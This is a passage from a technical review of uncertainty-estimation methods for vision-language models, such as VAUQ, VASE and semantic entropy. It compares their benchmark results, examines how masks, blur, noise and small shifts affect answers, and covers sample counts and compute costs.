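Park and colleagues tested four VLMs: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Besides MM-Vet and VILP, they used VisualCoT, which marks the region of each image that holds the evidence for the answer, and CVBench, a multiple-choice test of spatial relations, counting and depth. They used GPT-5 to judge three times whether each free-form answer matched the reference, and took the majority verdict. The table averages AUROC over the four models.

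| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILP | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| MM-Vet | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.811 |
| VisualCoT | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.758 |
| CVBench | 0.653 | 0.702 | 0.715 |

VAUQ ranked first among nine methods in 14 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, although two of those leads were only 0.001. VL-Uncertainty beat it in the other two, LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet and InternVL3.5 on VILP.

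The largest gain was on VILP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, where VAUQ scored 0.770 and the next-best method, semantic entropy, 0.637. Park and colleagues present this as a gain on images that contradict common knowledge, but half of the 600 VILP items in the test had ordinary images. VAUQ's margin over the next-best method was smaller for the larger LLaVA (0.060) and for Qwen2.5-VL (0.028).

Some of the competing methods may have performed below their best. Semantic entropy scored 0.601 for Qwen2.5-VL on MM-Vet, whereas Huy and colleagues measured 0.716 with a model from the same series. Huy and colleagues also found that semantic entropy outperformed VL-Uncertainty on that benchmark, while Park and colleagues found the reverse.

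The gains were much smaller on HallusionBench, another benchmark designed to separate errors of language from errors of vision. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAUQ scored 0.670 and VL-Uncertainty scored 0.651. For Qwen2.5-VL, VAUQ scored 0.743 and semantic entropy scored 0.740. If masking helped mainly by exposing answers that ignore the image, one would expect larger gains on a benchmark like this.

Speed is a clearer advantage. On VILP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full process took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty.

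### How much the mask adds

VAUQ combines two signals, but the main comparison leaves out the figure for one of them, the model's ordinary entropy with the full image. Without it, a reader can't tell how much of VAUQ's lead comes from masking. Park and colleagues do separate the two signals for VILP.

| AUROC on VILP | Ordinary images, LLaVA | Ordinary images, Qwen | Contradictory images, LLaVA | Contradictory images, Qwen |
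|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.445 |
| Image-information score alone | 0.609 | 0.565 | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Both combined | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.601 |

On ordinary images, adding the image-information score to entropy makes no real difference. When the image contradicts what the wording suggests, entropy is slightly worse than chance, because the model tends to be most confident when it repeats the expected answer. The image-information score does well on these images, and adding entropy makes it worse. Users won't know in advance which kind of image a new photograph is, so combining the two scores is a reasonable compromise. But the table suggests that a user with mostly ordinary photographs would gain little from masking.

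The best balance depends on the data. Park and colleagues used held-out questions to choose α and *K* separately for each model and benchmark. The chosen α ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 and *K* from 20 to 80. For both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, α was only 0.1 on MM-Vet and VisualCoT, so the masked image had little weight in the score. They call the method training-free. The VLM needs no training, but choosing the settings this way requires answers already marked right or wrong. Semantic entropy needs no such tuning when it is evaluated by AUROC.

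The settings carried over from one benchmark to another in at least one case. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.723 on CVBench with settings chosen on MM-Vet, compared with 0.732 with settings tuned on CVBench itself. VL-Uncertainty scored 0.711.

Park and colleagues also used VisualCoT's marked evidence to test the placement of the mask.

| AUROC on VisualCoT | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
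| Random mask | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| Whole image blank | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.759 |
| Most-attended patches (VAUQ) | 0.778 | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| Marked evidence | 0.786 | 0.692 | 0.777 |

Masking the right place helps, and choosing that place by attention works nearly as well as knowing where the evidence is. More surprisingly, a blank image scores only 0.011 to 0.026 below VAUQ's own mask and narrowly beats every rival method on this benchmark for all three models. It also needs no attention weights, so it would suit a system that exposes its next-token probabilities but not its internals. However, every row includes the same entropy term, so some of the blank image's success may come from that term rather than from removing the image.

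### Counting only the words that depend on the image

Hoche and colleagues remove the image for a different purpose. Their method, VIG-TUQ (May 2026), starts from the observation that most words in an answer have little bearing on whether it is right. In "The man is holding an umbrella", uncertainty about "umbrella" matters more than uncertainty about "is".

The program finds the important words by calculating the next-token probabilities at each position with and without the image. It measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It then divides each token's divergence by the total for the answer, so the weights add up to 1. It derives a similar set of weights from each token's attention to the image. The final score is the sum of the tokens' entropies, each multiplied by a mixture of its two weights.

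VIG-TUQ's weights always add up to 1, so it can't penalise an answer as a whole for ignoring the image. Even if removing the image barely affects any word, dividing the small differences by their total still gives weights that add up to 1. If the answer is a single token, that token gets all the weight, so the method ranks such answers exactly as ordinary entropy would.

Hoche and colleagues tested VIG-TUQ on seven models and four benchmarks, including OK-VQA and VQA-RAD. The average AUROC was 0.633 for ordinary token entropy and 0.662 for VIG-TUQ. Most of the improvement came from attention. The average was 0.656 with only the attention weights and 0.634 with only the weights from removing the image. Semantic entropy averaged 0.649 and took more than three times as long.

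### When a surviving answer is right

A model will correctly answer that an ordinary banana is yellow with or without the picture. Removing the image likewise doesn't change the answer to any other question that common knowledge can settle. This is probably why the image-information score did so much worse than entropy on VILP's ordinary images. VAUQ handles this problem only through α, which has to be low for data like this and higher when the images often contradict common knowledge. VASE avoids it by leaving the score unchanged when the distortion has no effect, but it then also misses wrong answers based on prior expectations rather than the image.

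A warning that an answer didn't come from the image can be useful even when the answer is correct. If 95% of the X-rays in a clinic show no collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no" without using the scan will be right 95% of the time. The doctor would still want to know that the answer didn't come from the scan, but AUROC counts every warning about a correct answer as a false alarm.

### Evidence in several places

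If a shop has its name on both the window and the awning, masking the window won't change the answer to "What is this shop called?". The test then suggests that the answer didn't depend on the image, even though it came entirely from the image. Distorting or blanking the whole image avoids this problem. A partial mask has to cover every copy of the evidence, which may explain why VAUQ did worse with small masks. Park and colleagues show a failure of this kind on an image with several dominant objects, where the attention weights miss some of the relevant information.

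Counting questions pose another problem. If a photograph shows five people and the mask hides two, the model may switch from a confident "five" to an equally confident "three". VAUQ would register no change, for the same reason that it can miss the switch from "green" to "yellow".

The mask may also miss small things, although this is hard to judge from the published test. Park and colleagues compared the most-attended regions with hand-drawn outlines of objects, scoring each match by the shared area as a percentage of the area covered by either. The score was 70% for pasta, which tends to fill the picture, but only 21% for signs and 15% for pens. A low score can mean that the mask is in the wrong place or just that it is too big. If a pen takes up 9% of an image, a mask that covers 60% of the image, including the whole pen, scores 15%.

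VAUQ can give false reassurance when the model's attention falls on entirely the wrong part of the image. Suppose the model answers "rucksack" to "What is the man holding?" because it attended to his back. The mask will cover the rucksack, the model will become uncertain, and VAUQ will treat this as evidence for the answer. Masking the man's hands would have revealed the mistake, but VAUQ has no independent way to identify them as the relevant part.

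### When the mask itself misleads

A model can mistake a mask for part of the scene. If a grey rectangle covers the man's hands, the model might confidently answer that he is holding a sign. On a chest X-ray, where air looks dark, a black rectangle could pass for a collapsed lung. The answer then changes because of what the mask added, so the change is weak evidence that the model had relied on what the mask covered.

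VAUQ blocks attention to the patches instead of painting shapes over the image. This may hide less than it appears to, because the image encoder has usually mixed information between patches before the blocking. A patch beside the umbrella may still contain information about it.

VASE adds noise to the whole X-ray, so it creates no false object. But a model should ideally decline to answer when an X-ray is unreadable, and VASE has no obvious way to reward this. If all ten answers about the distorted X-ray in the earlier example were "I can't tell", they would form a third cluster, and the contrast would give 1.4 for effusion, 0.6 for atelectasis and −1 for the refusal. Dropping the negative value and rescaling the others gives 0.7 and 0.3 again, so the model gets the same score for declining as it would if the distortion had not changed its answers.

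Hoche and colleagues compared masking the parts of an image that receive the most attention with masking random parts. They used the average probability of the answer's tokens to predict whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers on VQA-RAD were correct. AUROC was 0.687 with the original image, 0.569 after masking the 10% of visual tokens with the most attention, and 0.629 after masking a random 10%. The larger drop from masking high-attention tokens suggests that attention does identify the parts of the image that most affect the model's answer. But the random mask caused about half as large a drop, and Hoche and colleagues acknowledge that masking may itself produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A method that compares the model's confidence with and without a mask should therefore account for the change in confidence that a mask of the same size elsewhere would cause, but neither VASE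 nor VAUQ subtracts this baseline.

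## Which image changes leave the evidence intact

Whether an image change leaves the evidence intact depends on the question. A light blur, for example, preserves colours but can make small print unreadable. The table covers other changes and questions, assuming each change is mild.

| Change | Usually safe for | Risky for |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Colour, left and right, presence of large objects | Small print and small medical findings, because blur averages away fine detail; counting, because neighbouring objects merge |
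| Noise | Colour, left and right, counting, presence of large objects | Thin lettering and faint medical findings, which may stand out no more than the grain does |
| Crop | Colour, print and objects near the centre | Counting, and anything near the edge, because the crop may cut it off |
| Rotation | Colour, counting, object presence, if the frame grows to fit | Left and right, when one object is almost directly above the other; small print, because redrawing the pixels softens it |
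| Mirror flip | Colour, counting, object presence | Left and right, which swap; print, which runs backwards; the side of the body a medical finding is on |
| Colour change | Left and right, counting, object presence, bold print | Colour; faint medical findings, if the contrast drops |
| Masking patches | Colour, position and presence of large objects | Small print, small medical findings and counting, because one patch can hide the evidence |

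The strength of the change also matters. Suppose a lamp is above a chair and slightly to its right. Turning the picture by 30° can move the lamp to the chair's left only if the line from the chair to the lamp is steeper than 60°. For a 10° turn, the line must be steeper than 80°.

Whether masking removes the evidence depends on how much of the image the evidence covers. If a program masks 30% of the patches at random, a medical finding that fits inside one patch disappears from about 30% of the copies. A model that reports the finding exactly when it is visible will split its answers 70/30. The semantic entropy is then 0.61 nats, even though the model's answer on the unmasked image was right. An object that covers four patches disappears completely from fewer than 1% of the copies.

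A language model can help identify which questions an image change should not affect. Rosenfeld and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the NaturalBench questions whose answers depend on the image's orientation, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" but not "Is the man wearing a gray suit?" When they rotated the images through a full circle in 30° steps, answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often. Many answers to the other questions changed too, although rotation does not affect which answer is correct.

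### Small print

Text in an image is a hard case because losing a few pixels can turn one character into another. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested six VLMs on 100 questions that require reading, using 18 image changes. To make the changes comparable, they set the strength of each with LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person. The table gives the average share of its original accuracy that a model lost.

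| Change | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 45% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 27% |
| Slight rotation | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Brightness | 6% |
| Contrast | 4% |

Out-of-focus blur, the closest of these to the blur in VL-Uncertainty, reduced accuracy more than twice as much as noise that changed the image's appearance equally. So a method that blurs a receipt and asks for the total will often get a new answer because the digits have become illegible. In the main test, with 18 models, the worst change reduced accuracy to an average of 83% of its original level on documents and similar text, but to only 68% on charts, geometry diagrams and tables.

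Studies of other kinds of image produce different rankings. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that VLMs cope fairly well with many common corruptions of object photographs, but less well with noise, motion blur, out-of-focus blur and snow. In an older test, *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), corruptions reduced accuracy by 6–24%, and a type of noise and a type of blur had the strongest effects. *PARC* (2025) found that lighting changes did the most damage of any image change that should have left the answer the same, whereas brightness changes did very little in Cheng and colleagues' test. The questions and the strengths of the image changes differ between these studies, so a ranking from one may not hold for another.

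The effect of blur may also depend on the model's image encoder. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which process an image at varying resolutions, may partly compensate for blur, while encoders with a fixed resolution may lose fine detail more readily. This is a hypothesis, and the models also differ in size and numerical precision.

### Shifts of a few pixels

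Even changes that leave almost all of an image in place can alter an answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether there were two monarch butterflies in a picture, and it answered "yes", then "no" after they shifted the image two pixels to the left. The shift is barely visible to a person, but it changes what falls inside each of the model's image patches.

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of each image by shifting, cropping or padding it by up to 16 pixels, shrinking it to 90% of its original size, rotating it 30° in either direction, or writing text across it. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Neither study used random decoding on the open models, so any change in those models' answers came from the altered image. The table gives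 the share of altered copies for which the answer differed from the one given for the original image.

| Change | Qwen3-VL-2B, SEED-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, NaturalBench | GPT-4o, NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 6% | 8% |
| Crop or border | 6.5% | 7% | 8% |
| Smaller size | 7.9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8% | 8% |

About one answer in 15 changes after a small shift of the image, but testing several shifted copies makes at least one change more likely. Shifts changed the answer at least once for 17% of the images with each of the two Qwen models and 19% with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial systems can give slightly different answers to identical inputs, so a small part of GPT-4o's variation may be unrelated to the images.

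Larger models did not give steadier answers in Wani and colleagues' test. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B, but at least one altered copy changed its answer for 67% of images, compared with 47% for the smaller model. Those percentages include copies with writing on them, which can change many answers. In the other study, instructions such as "Answer 'No'" changed 34% of GPT-4o's answers and affected 92% of the images at least once. A program that labels its masks or adds a caption to the image therefore adds text that could itself change the answer.

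Answers to questions about counting and text were the least stable. On SEED-Bench, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of questions in each of these categories, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. Some of the changed counts may have been reasonable, because a strip shifted off one side of the picture reappears on the other, and that strip could include part of a person.

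### Changed answers and wrong answers

Under these small changes, wrong answers changed more often than right ones. Wani and colleagues counted how often answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Combining these counts with the total number of changes gives a rough rate of change for right and wrong answers.

| Change | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | Net change in accuracy |
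|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4% | 10% | −0.3 points |
| Crop or border | 4% | 10% | −0.3 points |
| Rotation | 9% | 17% | −1.8 points |

Shifts and small crops come close to what an uncertainty method needs. They barely affect accuracy, so they leave the evidence largely intact, and a wrong answer is more than twice as likely to change as a right one. But a single shift leaves about 90% of wrong answers unchanged. Rotation changes more of the wrong answers, but it also changes more of the right ones and lowers accuracy.

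Combining many changes gives a clearer signal. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 79% of the time overall and 88% of the time when its answer stayed the same under every change to the image. This implies that answers that changed at least once were right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing between two options. Changes in small open models' answers also helped predict whether a commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right. At 92% precision, a classifier trained on these changes identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence.

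On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, Wani and colleagues found that the model answers "no" to nearly everything when the image is blank, and that altering an image also pushes its answers toward "no". Altering the image can therefore reveal a wrong "yes" by changing it to "no", but a wrong "no" will tend to stay the same. If medical models behave similarly, a model that misses a collapsed lung could keep answering "no" under blur or noise, making the wrong answer look very reliable.

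### Two tests of image operations

Zhang et al. and Huy et al. each compared several image operations to choose one for their method. For VL-Uncertainty, Zhang et al. tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions of MM-Vet, with five altered copies of each image.

| Operation | Strength | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Radius of 0.6 to 1.4 pixels | 82.11% |
| Sharpening | 0.1 to 0.5 | 74.31% |
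| Gaussian noise | Scale of 0.05 to 0.25 | 73.85% |
| Random black pixels | 5% to 25% of pixels | 73.85% |
| Brightness | 0.8 to 1.3 times | 72.94% |
| Black and white specks | Similar to black pixels | 72.02% |
| Shift | Up, down, left and right | 72.02% |
| Contrast | 0.8 to 1.3 times | 71.56% |
| Flip | Two horizontal, three vertical | 71.56% |
| Rotation | Up to 40° either way | 70.18% |
| Crop | To between 95% and 75% of original size | 67.43% |
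| Erasing a square | 50 to 250 pixels wide | 64.68% |

They conclude that blur works because it preserves the meaning of the image, and they class shifting, flipping, rotation, cropping and erasing as altering it. Those five average about 4 points less than the six meaning-preserving operations other than blur, but the gap shrinks to 1.8 points, or four questions, when cropping and erasing are excluded.

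Blur, noise, sharpening and brightness changes all preserve the image's meaning, so that can't explain why blur did so much better than the others. Blur's score of 82.11% comes from the full method, which also rewords the question, so the other operations presumably used rewording too. If so, the fair comparison is rewording with an unchanged image, which scored 74.31%, and only blur beat that. If the other operations were run without rewording, the matching score for blur is 77.06%, and its lead over sharpening falls to six questions.

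The scores for combined operations also fit the explanation badly. Cropping alone scored 67.43%, while cropping with a fixed blur scored 76.15%, which is 19 more correct answers. If cropping scored poorly because it removed evidence, blurring what was left should not have raised the score. Rotating and shifting the image together also scored higher than doing either alone. Chance differences between runs probably explain part of the ranking.

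Huy and colleagues kept the question fixed and measured AUROC on the 1,145 questions of AOKVQA. The first row gives the result for their scoring rule with an unaltered image.

| Operation | Strength | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.711 | 0.745 |
| Rotation, shift, scaling and shear | Up to 10°, 5% of image size, 5% and 10° | 0.759 | 0.742 |
| Colour, brightness and contrast | Mostly 0.6 to 1.4 times | 0.764 | 0.754 |
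| Gaussian blur | Radius of 1% of image size | 0.749 | 0.782 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 20 | 0.783 | 0.778 |
| Masked patches | Best of 10% to 40% of the image | 0.793 | 0.783 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, every operation scored at least 0.038 higher than the unaltered image, so the choice of operation mattered less than making some change. On Gemma3, geometric changes didn't help and colour changes helped very little. Masks scored highest on both models, whereas erasing came last in the other test. Adding noise to the visual tokens, which requires access to the model's internals, scored 0.785 and 0.780, almost the same as adding noise to the pixels.

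### Why the rankings differ

Operations with the same name differed in strength. A blur radius of 1% of image size is 6.4 pixels on an image 640 pixels wide, which is several times the strongest blur in VL-Uncertainty if both papers define "radius" the same way. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' strongest noise was about three times that of Huy and colleagues. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, Zhang and colleagues' strengths run from about 13 to 64, assuming they are fractions of the full range, while Huy and colleagues used 20.

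A solid square 250 pixels wide covers a quarter of a 500-by-500 image and can hide the only object that matters, whereas scattered patches usually leave part of every large object visible, even when they cover more of the image. Masking also had an advantage in the second comparison, because Huy and colleagues tried several mask sizes and reported the best result. Its lead over noise was only 0.010 on one model and 0.005 on the other, which could easily be due to chance.

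The two papers also used different measures, and an operation that raises every score slightly can change detection accuracy without changing AUROC. If erasing hides the answer completely, a model may make the same guess five times. The entropy is then 0, and the program will pass the answer even if it is wrong.

The number of questions limits both tests, especially the one on MM-Vet. Most operations there fall between 70% and 74%, a difference of nine questions, which is too small to rank them. AOKVQA is five times larger, and on it noise was better than blur by 0.034 on Qwen2.5-VL but worse by 0.004 on Gemma3. The tests give no good reason to prefer blur in general, and some reason to avoid large crops and solid masks.

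### How strong the change should be

Zhang and colleagues also varied the blur, keeping everything else the same.

| Blur radii, in pixels | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 75.69% |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 74.31% |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 82.11% |
| 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 76.15% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend a medium gap between blur radii, so that the copies differ enough but not too much. But the second and third rows share three of their five radii, and replacing the other two added 17 correct verdicts. The second row's score also equals the score for rewording without blur. Blur clearly outperforms sharpening at only one of these four settings, the one they adopted.

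The effect of a blur radius set in pixels also depends on the image's size. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 pixels across. A blur of 1.4 pixels is unchanged on a photograph 336 pixels wide, but on one four times as wide it shrinks to about a third of a pixel and nearly vanishes. Testers can get the same effect on every image by setting the radius as a share of image size or by applying the blur after resizing.

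Huy and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to 500. AUROC was highest at 20 and fell slightly at higher strengths, which they take as support for staying close to the original image. Because 20 was the lowest strength tested, the best value could be lower.

The fall is surprisingly small. At 500, the noise is about twice the range of pixel values. If the program clips values to between 0 and 255, it turns roughly 80% of mid-grey pixel values fully dark or fully bright. Large light and dark areas would survive, because averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise, but small print would not. The score still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a good AUROC doesn't show that a change left the evidence intact.

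*RECAP* (2026) tests noise at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range. It describes the strongest level, about 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, as clearly visible but weak enough that people can still identify what the question refers to. By that standard, noise of 20 on the same scale should be safe for most questions about objects, though it may still hide a faint line on an X-ray.

### Noise inside and outside the relevant objects

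Noise could make answers vary just by disturbing the model, wherever in the image it falls. To check, Huy and colleagues used SAM3, a model that outlines objects, to find the objects named in each AOKVQA question and its answers. They then added noise either inside or outside the outlined areas.

| Where the noise falls | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (from the separate component test) | 71.1 |
| Outside the relevant objects | 75.2 |
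| Whole image | 78.3 |
| Inside the relevant objects | 79.1 |

Adding noise to the relevant objects helped more than adding it to the rest of the image, and the scores for the whole image had a correlation of 0.6 with the scores for those objects. Huy and colleagues conclude that their method reflects ambiguity in the image and not just instability caused by noise.

Noise outside the relevant objects raised AUROC by 4.1 points, more than half the gain from noise over the whole image. The surroundings may contain useful evidence, since a kitchen makes it more likely that a blurred object is a kettle. But some of the gain could come from a general disturbance that affects uncertain answers more than certain ones. Adding noise to an irrelevant area of the same size as the relevant objects would help separate the two explanations.

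There is little need to find the relevant area before adding noise. Adding noise inside that area scored only 0.8 points higher than adding it everywhere, too small a difference to rely on. Finding the area also requires a second model, and finding the objects named in the answers requires knowing the possible answers.

These tests support using small image changes to detect errors on AOKVQA. They don't establish that the correct answer could still be found in every noisy copy, because Huy and colleagues give no accuracy for the altered images. They also don't cover small print or medical scans, where the same noise may do more harm. Wani and colleagues provide some separate evidence that small geometric changes have small effects. In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting an image moved the internal representation of the answer 4% as far, on average, as switching to an unrelated image did, and rotating the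 image moved it 9% as far.

### Crops and single claims

A crop can also make evidence easier to see. If the price of a coffee takes up a tiny part of a café photograph, enlarging the menu gives the model more pixels to read. If the model then changes its answer, the new answer may well be right.

*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses crops to check individual claims in a longer answer. For each claim with an uncertainty above 0.3, the program looks for areas that received less than 20% of the model's peak attention. It crops each area at magnifications of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, and asks a direct question, such as whether a particular object is visible there. This method re-examines areas the model may have overlooked, whereas VAUQ hides the areas the model attended to most.

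Correct answers can differ between crops. Suppose an answer mentions a dog, and the program checks it by asking whether each crop shows a dog. If the only dog is in the bottom left corner, "no" is correct for crops of the other corners. One clear "yes" is enough to support the claim, so the program should not take a majority vote. But each extra crop is another chance for a false positive. If the model wrongly reports a dog in 5% of crops without one, and these errors are independent, nine such crops will produce at least one false positive 37% of the time. Counts are harder to check because the program has to determine whether two crops show the same person.

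Masks can also test single objects. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, combine two signals for each object: how much the model's prediction changes when a mask covers selected parts of the image, and how abruptly its attention to the image moves from one layer to the next. They report competitive results on several open models. Park and Li's *GLSim* (2025) leaves the image unaltered and compares the model's representation of an object with its representations of the whole image and of a local area. This removes the need to decide which crops or masks are safe, but requires access to the model's internals.

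### Checking a change before using it

Cheng and colleagues dropped pixelation from their benchmark even though it had the largest effect of the 18 changes. At moderate strength, it made the characters unrecognisable, so the questions could no longer be answered. Anyone who plans to use an image change to estimate uncertainty can check in advance whether the questions can still be answered from the changed image.

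1. Collect labelled examples of each type of question the system will face. Small print, counting and medical findings need separate sets, because a safe average can hide a failure on one of them.
2. Show people the altered images without the originals, and let them answer "can't tell". For medical scans, these people should be radiologists. If they do clearly worse than on the originals, weaken the change or don't use it for that type of question.
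3. Run the VLM on the original and altered images without random decoding, and compare its accuracy. Count the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, since a small net change can conceal many of both.
4. If people can still answer but the model's accuracy falls sharply, weaken the change. Otherwise many right answers will look doubtful just because the model copes badly with blur or rotation.
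5. Fix the strength, then test on new examples whether wrong answers vary more than right ones.

The second step is necessary even if the model's accuracy doesn't drop, because a model can still answer correctly about ordinary bananas after a mask has covered them. Only a person answering "can't tell" shows that the evidence is gone.

For the third step, a tester needs at least 1,000 examples of each type of question to confirm that accuracy falls by no more than a point or two. If 5% of answers switch between right and wrong, as with the small shifts on SEED-Bench, the net change in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 100 examples and 0.7 points with 1,000. Cheng and colleagues' pilot used 100 questions, and in 7 of 18 comparisons a model's accuracy went up when the Gaussian noise got stronger.

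## How many samples, and at what cost

Sampling more answers gives a finer-grained score, but each answer takes time, and an answer about a changed image usually takes longer than another answer about the same image.

### What five answers can show

Five answers can split between meanings in only seven ways, so their semantic entropy has seven possible values. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, at least 143 must share the same score, and usually far more will score 0.

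Ten answers can split in 42 ways, which give 39 different values. (Three pairs of splits coincide. For example, 6–2–1–1 and 4–3–3 both come to 1.09 nats.)

| Number of meanings | Entropy with five answers, in nats | Entropy with ten answers, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.50, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.61, 0.67, 0.69 |
| Three | 0.95, 1.05 | 8 values from 0.64 to 1.09 |
| Four or more | 1.33, 1.61 | 26 values from 0.94 to 2.30 |

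Ties matter because AUROC counts a tie between a right answer and a wrong one as half a success. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives its more likely answer 90% of the time on questions it gets right and 60% on questions it gets wrong. Going from five samples to ten reduces ties from 21% to 6% of right-wrong pairs and raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.94.

Real gains are smaller, because some wrong answers hardly vary between samples. Across twelve models, Seifi and colleagues found that going from five samples to ten raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.68 to 0.71. On ScienceQA, it rose from 0.73 to 0.79. Answers to those multiple-choice questions mostly fall into one or two clusters, so a few more samples can separate many answers that were tied at an entropy of 0.

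Small samples also miss meanings altogether. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete semantic entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100, using five language models and text-only questions. The ten-sample values were too low on average. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number they saw only once. If *k* meanings appear among *n* answers, and *f* of them appear only once, the simplest estimate of the total number of meanings is

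*kn* / (*n* − *f*).

Six answers of "pouch", three of "bag" and one of "pocket" give an estimate of 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.3 meanings. A refined version of the correction brought the entropy closer to the reference in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. But if all ten answers agree, *f* is 0 and the estimate stays at one meaning, so the correction doesn't help detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

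### Where the gains level off

Huy and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies and the temperature for Visual Semantic Entropy, using Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 on AOKVQA. AUROC rose most between five and about 15 to 20 copies, and copies beyond 15 added little. Temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 worked best because lower ones made the answers too similar. Their default of ten copies is therefore slightly below the point where more copies add little.

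With semantic entropy on unchanged images, the curve is flatter. Seifi and colleagues tested this on Qwen models and a subset of their benchmarks.

| Samples | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

They describe the returns as diminishing, which is fair for AUROC. But coverage rose by half, so a system with 20 samples could answer more questions at the same error rate. Coverage depends on the most certain answers, and 20 matching answers are better evidence of certainty than five. The test was small, though, so the rise may be partly luck.

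The main methods differ a good deal in how many answers they use by default.

| Method | New answers per question | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Nothing |
| Khan and Fu's rephrasings | 5 | Question |
| VL-Uncertainty | 5 | Image and question |
| Divergence and conflict (Shi and colleagues) | 10 | Image and question |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | 10 | Image |
| UHP Detection | About 30 | Image or wording, with negation |
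| VASE | More than 20, by one account | Image, mildly and severely |
| VAUQ | None, but one extra pass over the original answer | Attention to part of the image |

VL-Uncertainty uses five answers, which is at the bottom of the range that Huy and colleagues tested, where extra samples helped most. But VL-Uncertainty blurs the image and rewords the question, while Huy and colleagues used noise, so the best number of answers may differ.

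### Processing the image once or many times

A VLM answers a question in three steps. It encodes the image, which takes time *E*. Its language model then reads the resulting image tokens and the question, which takes time *P*, and writes the answer, which takes time *G*.

Repeated sampling needs the first two steps only once, because the input is always the same. The original answer and *N* further ones take

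*E* + *P* + (*N* + 1)*G*.

With *N* changed images, the model has to repeat every step for every image:

(*N* + 1)(*E* + *P* + *G*).

The difference is *N*(*E* + *P*), so changing the image adds proportionally the most time when the image prompt is long and the answer is short. In the following calculation, the assumed times are 0.10 seconds for encoding, 0.15 seconds for reading the prompt, and 0.01 seconds for writing each token.

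| Original answer plus ten more | Answers of 5 tokens | Answers of 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 0.8 s | 16.8 s |
| Ten changed images | 3.3 s | 19.3 s |
| Ratio | 4.1 | 1.1 |

For one-word answers, the changed images take four times as long. For long descriptions, writing takes most of the time, so the difference nearly disappears. These totals assume the computer does one thing at a time. A server that handles several requests together will finish sooner, but it still has to encode and read every changed image.

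Published comparisons tend to leave out this difference. Seifi and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, so ten samples on one image and one on each of ten blurred images both count as 11 times the compute of a single answer. Huy and colleagues say that their method and semantic entropy need similar amounts of compute for sampling. That is reasonable if the software processes every request from scratch or the answers are long.

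In the short-answer example, 60 extra samples of the original image would take the same 3.3 seconds as ten changed images. Comparing accuracy at equal numbers of passes therefore favors the changed images. But the extra samples may not help much. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, all 60 samples will repeat it 55% of the time.

### What serving software reuses

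A language model stores intermediate results for each token as it reads a prompt. Serving software can keep these results and reuse them when another request begins with the same tokens, a technique called prefix caching. According to its *prefix caching* documentation, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, divides the prompt into blocks and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the block's tokens, any image in it and the previous block's hash.

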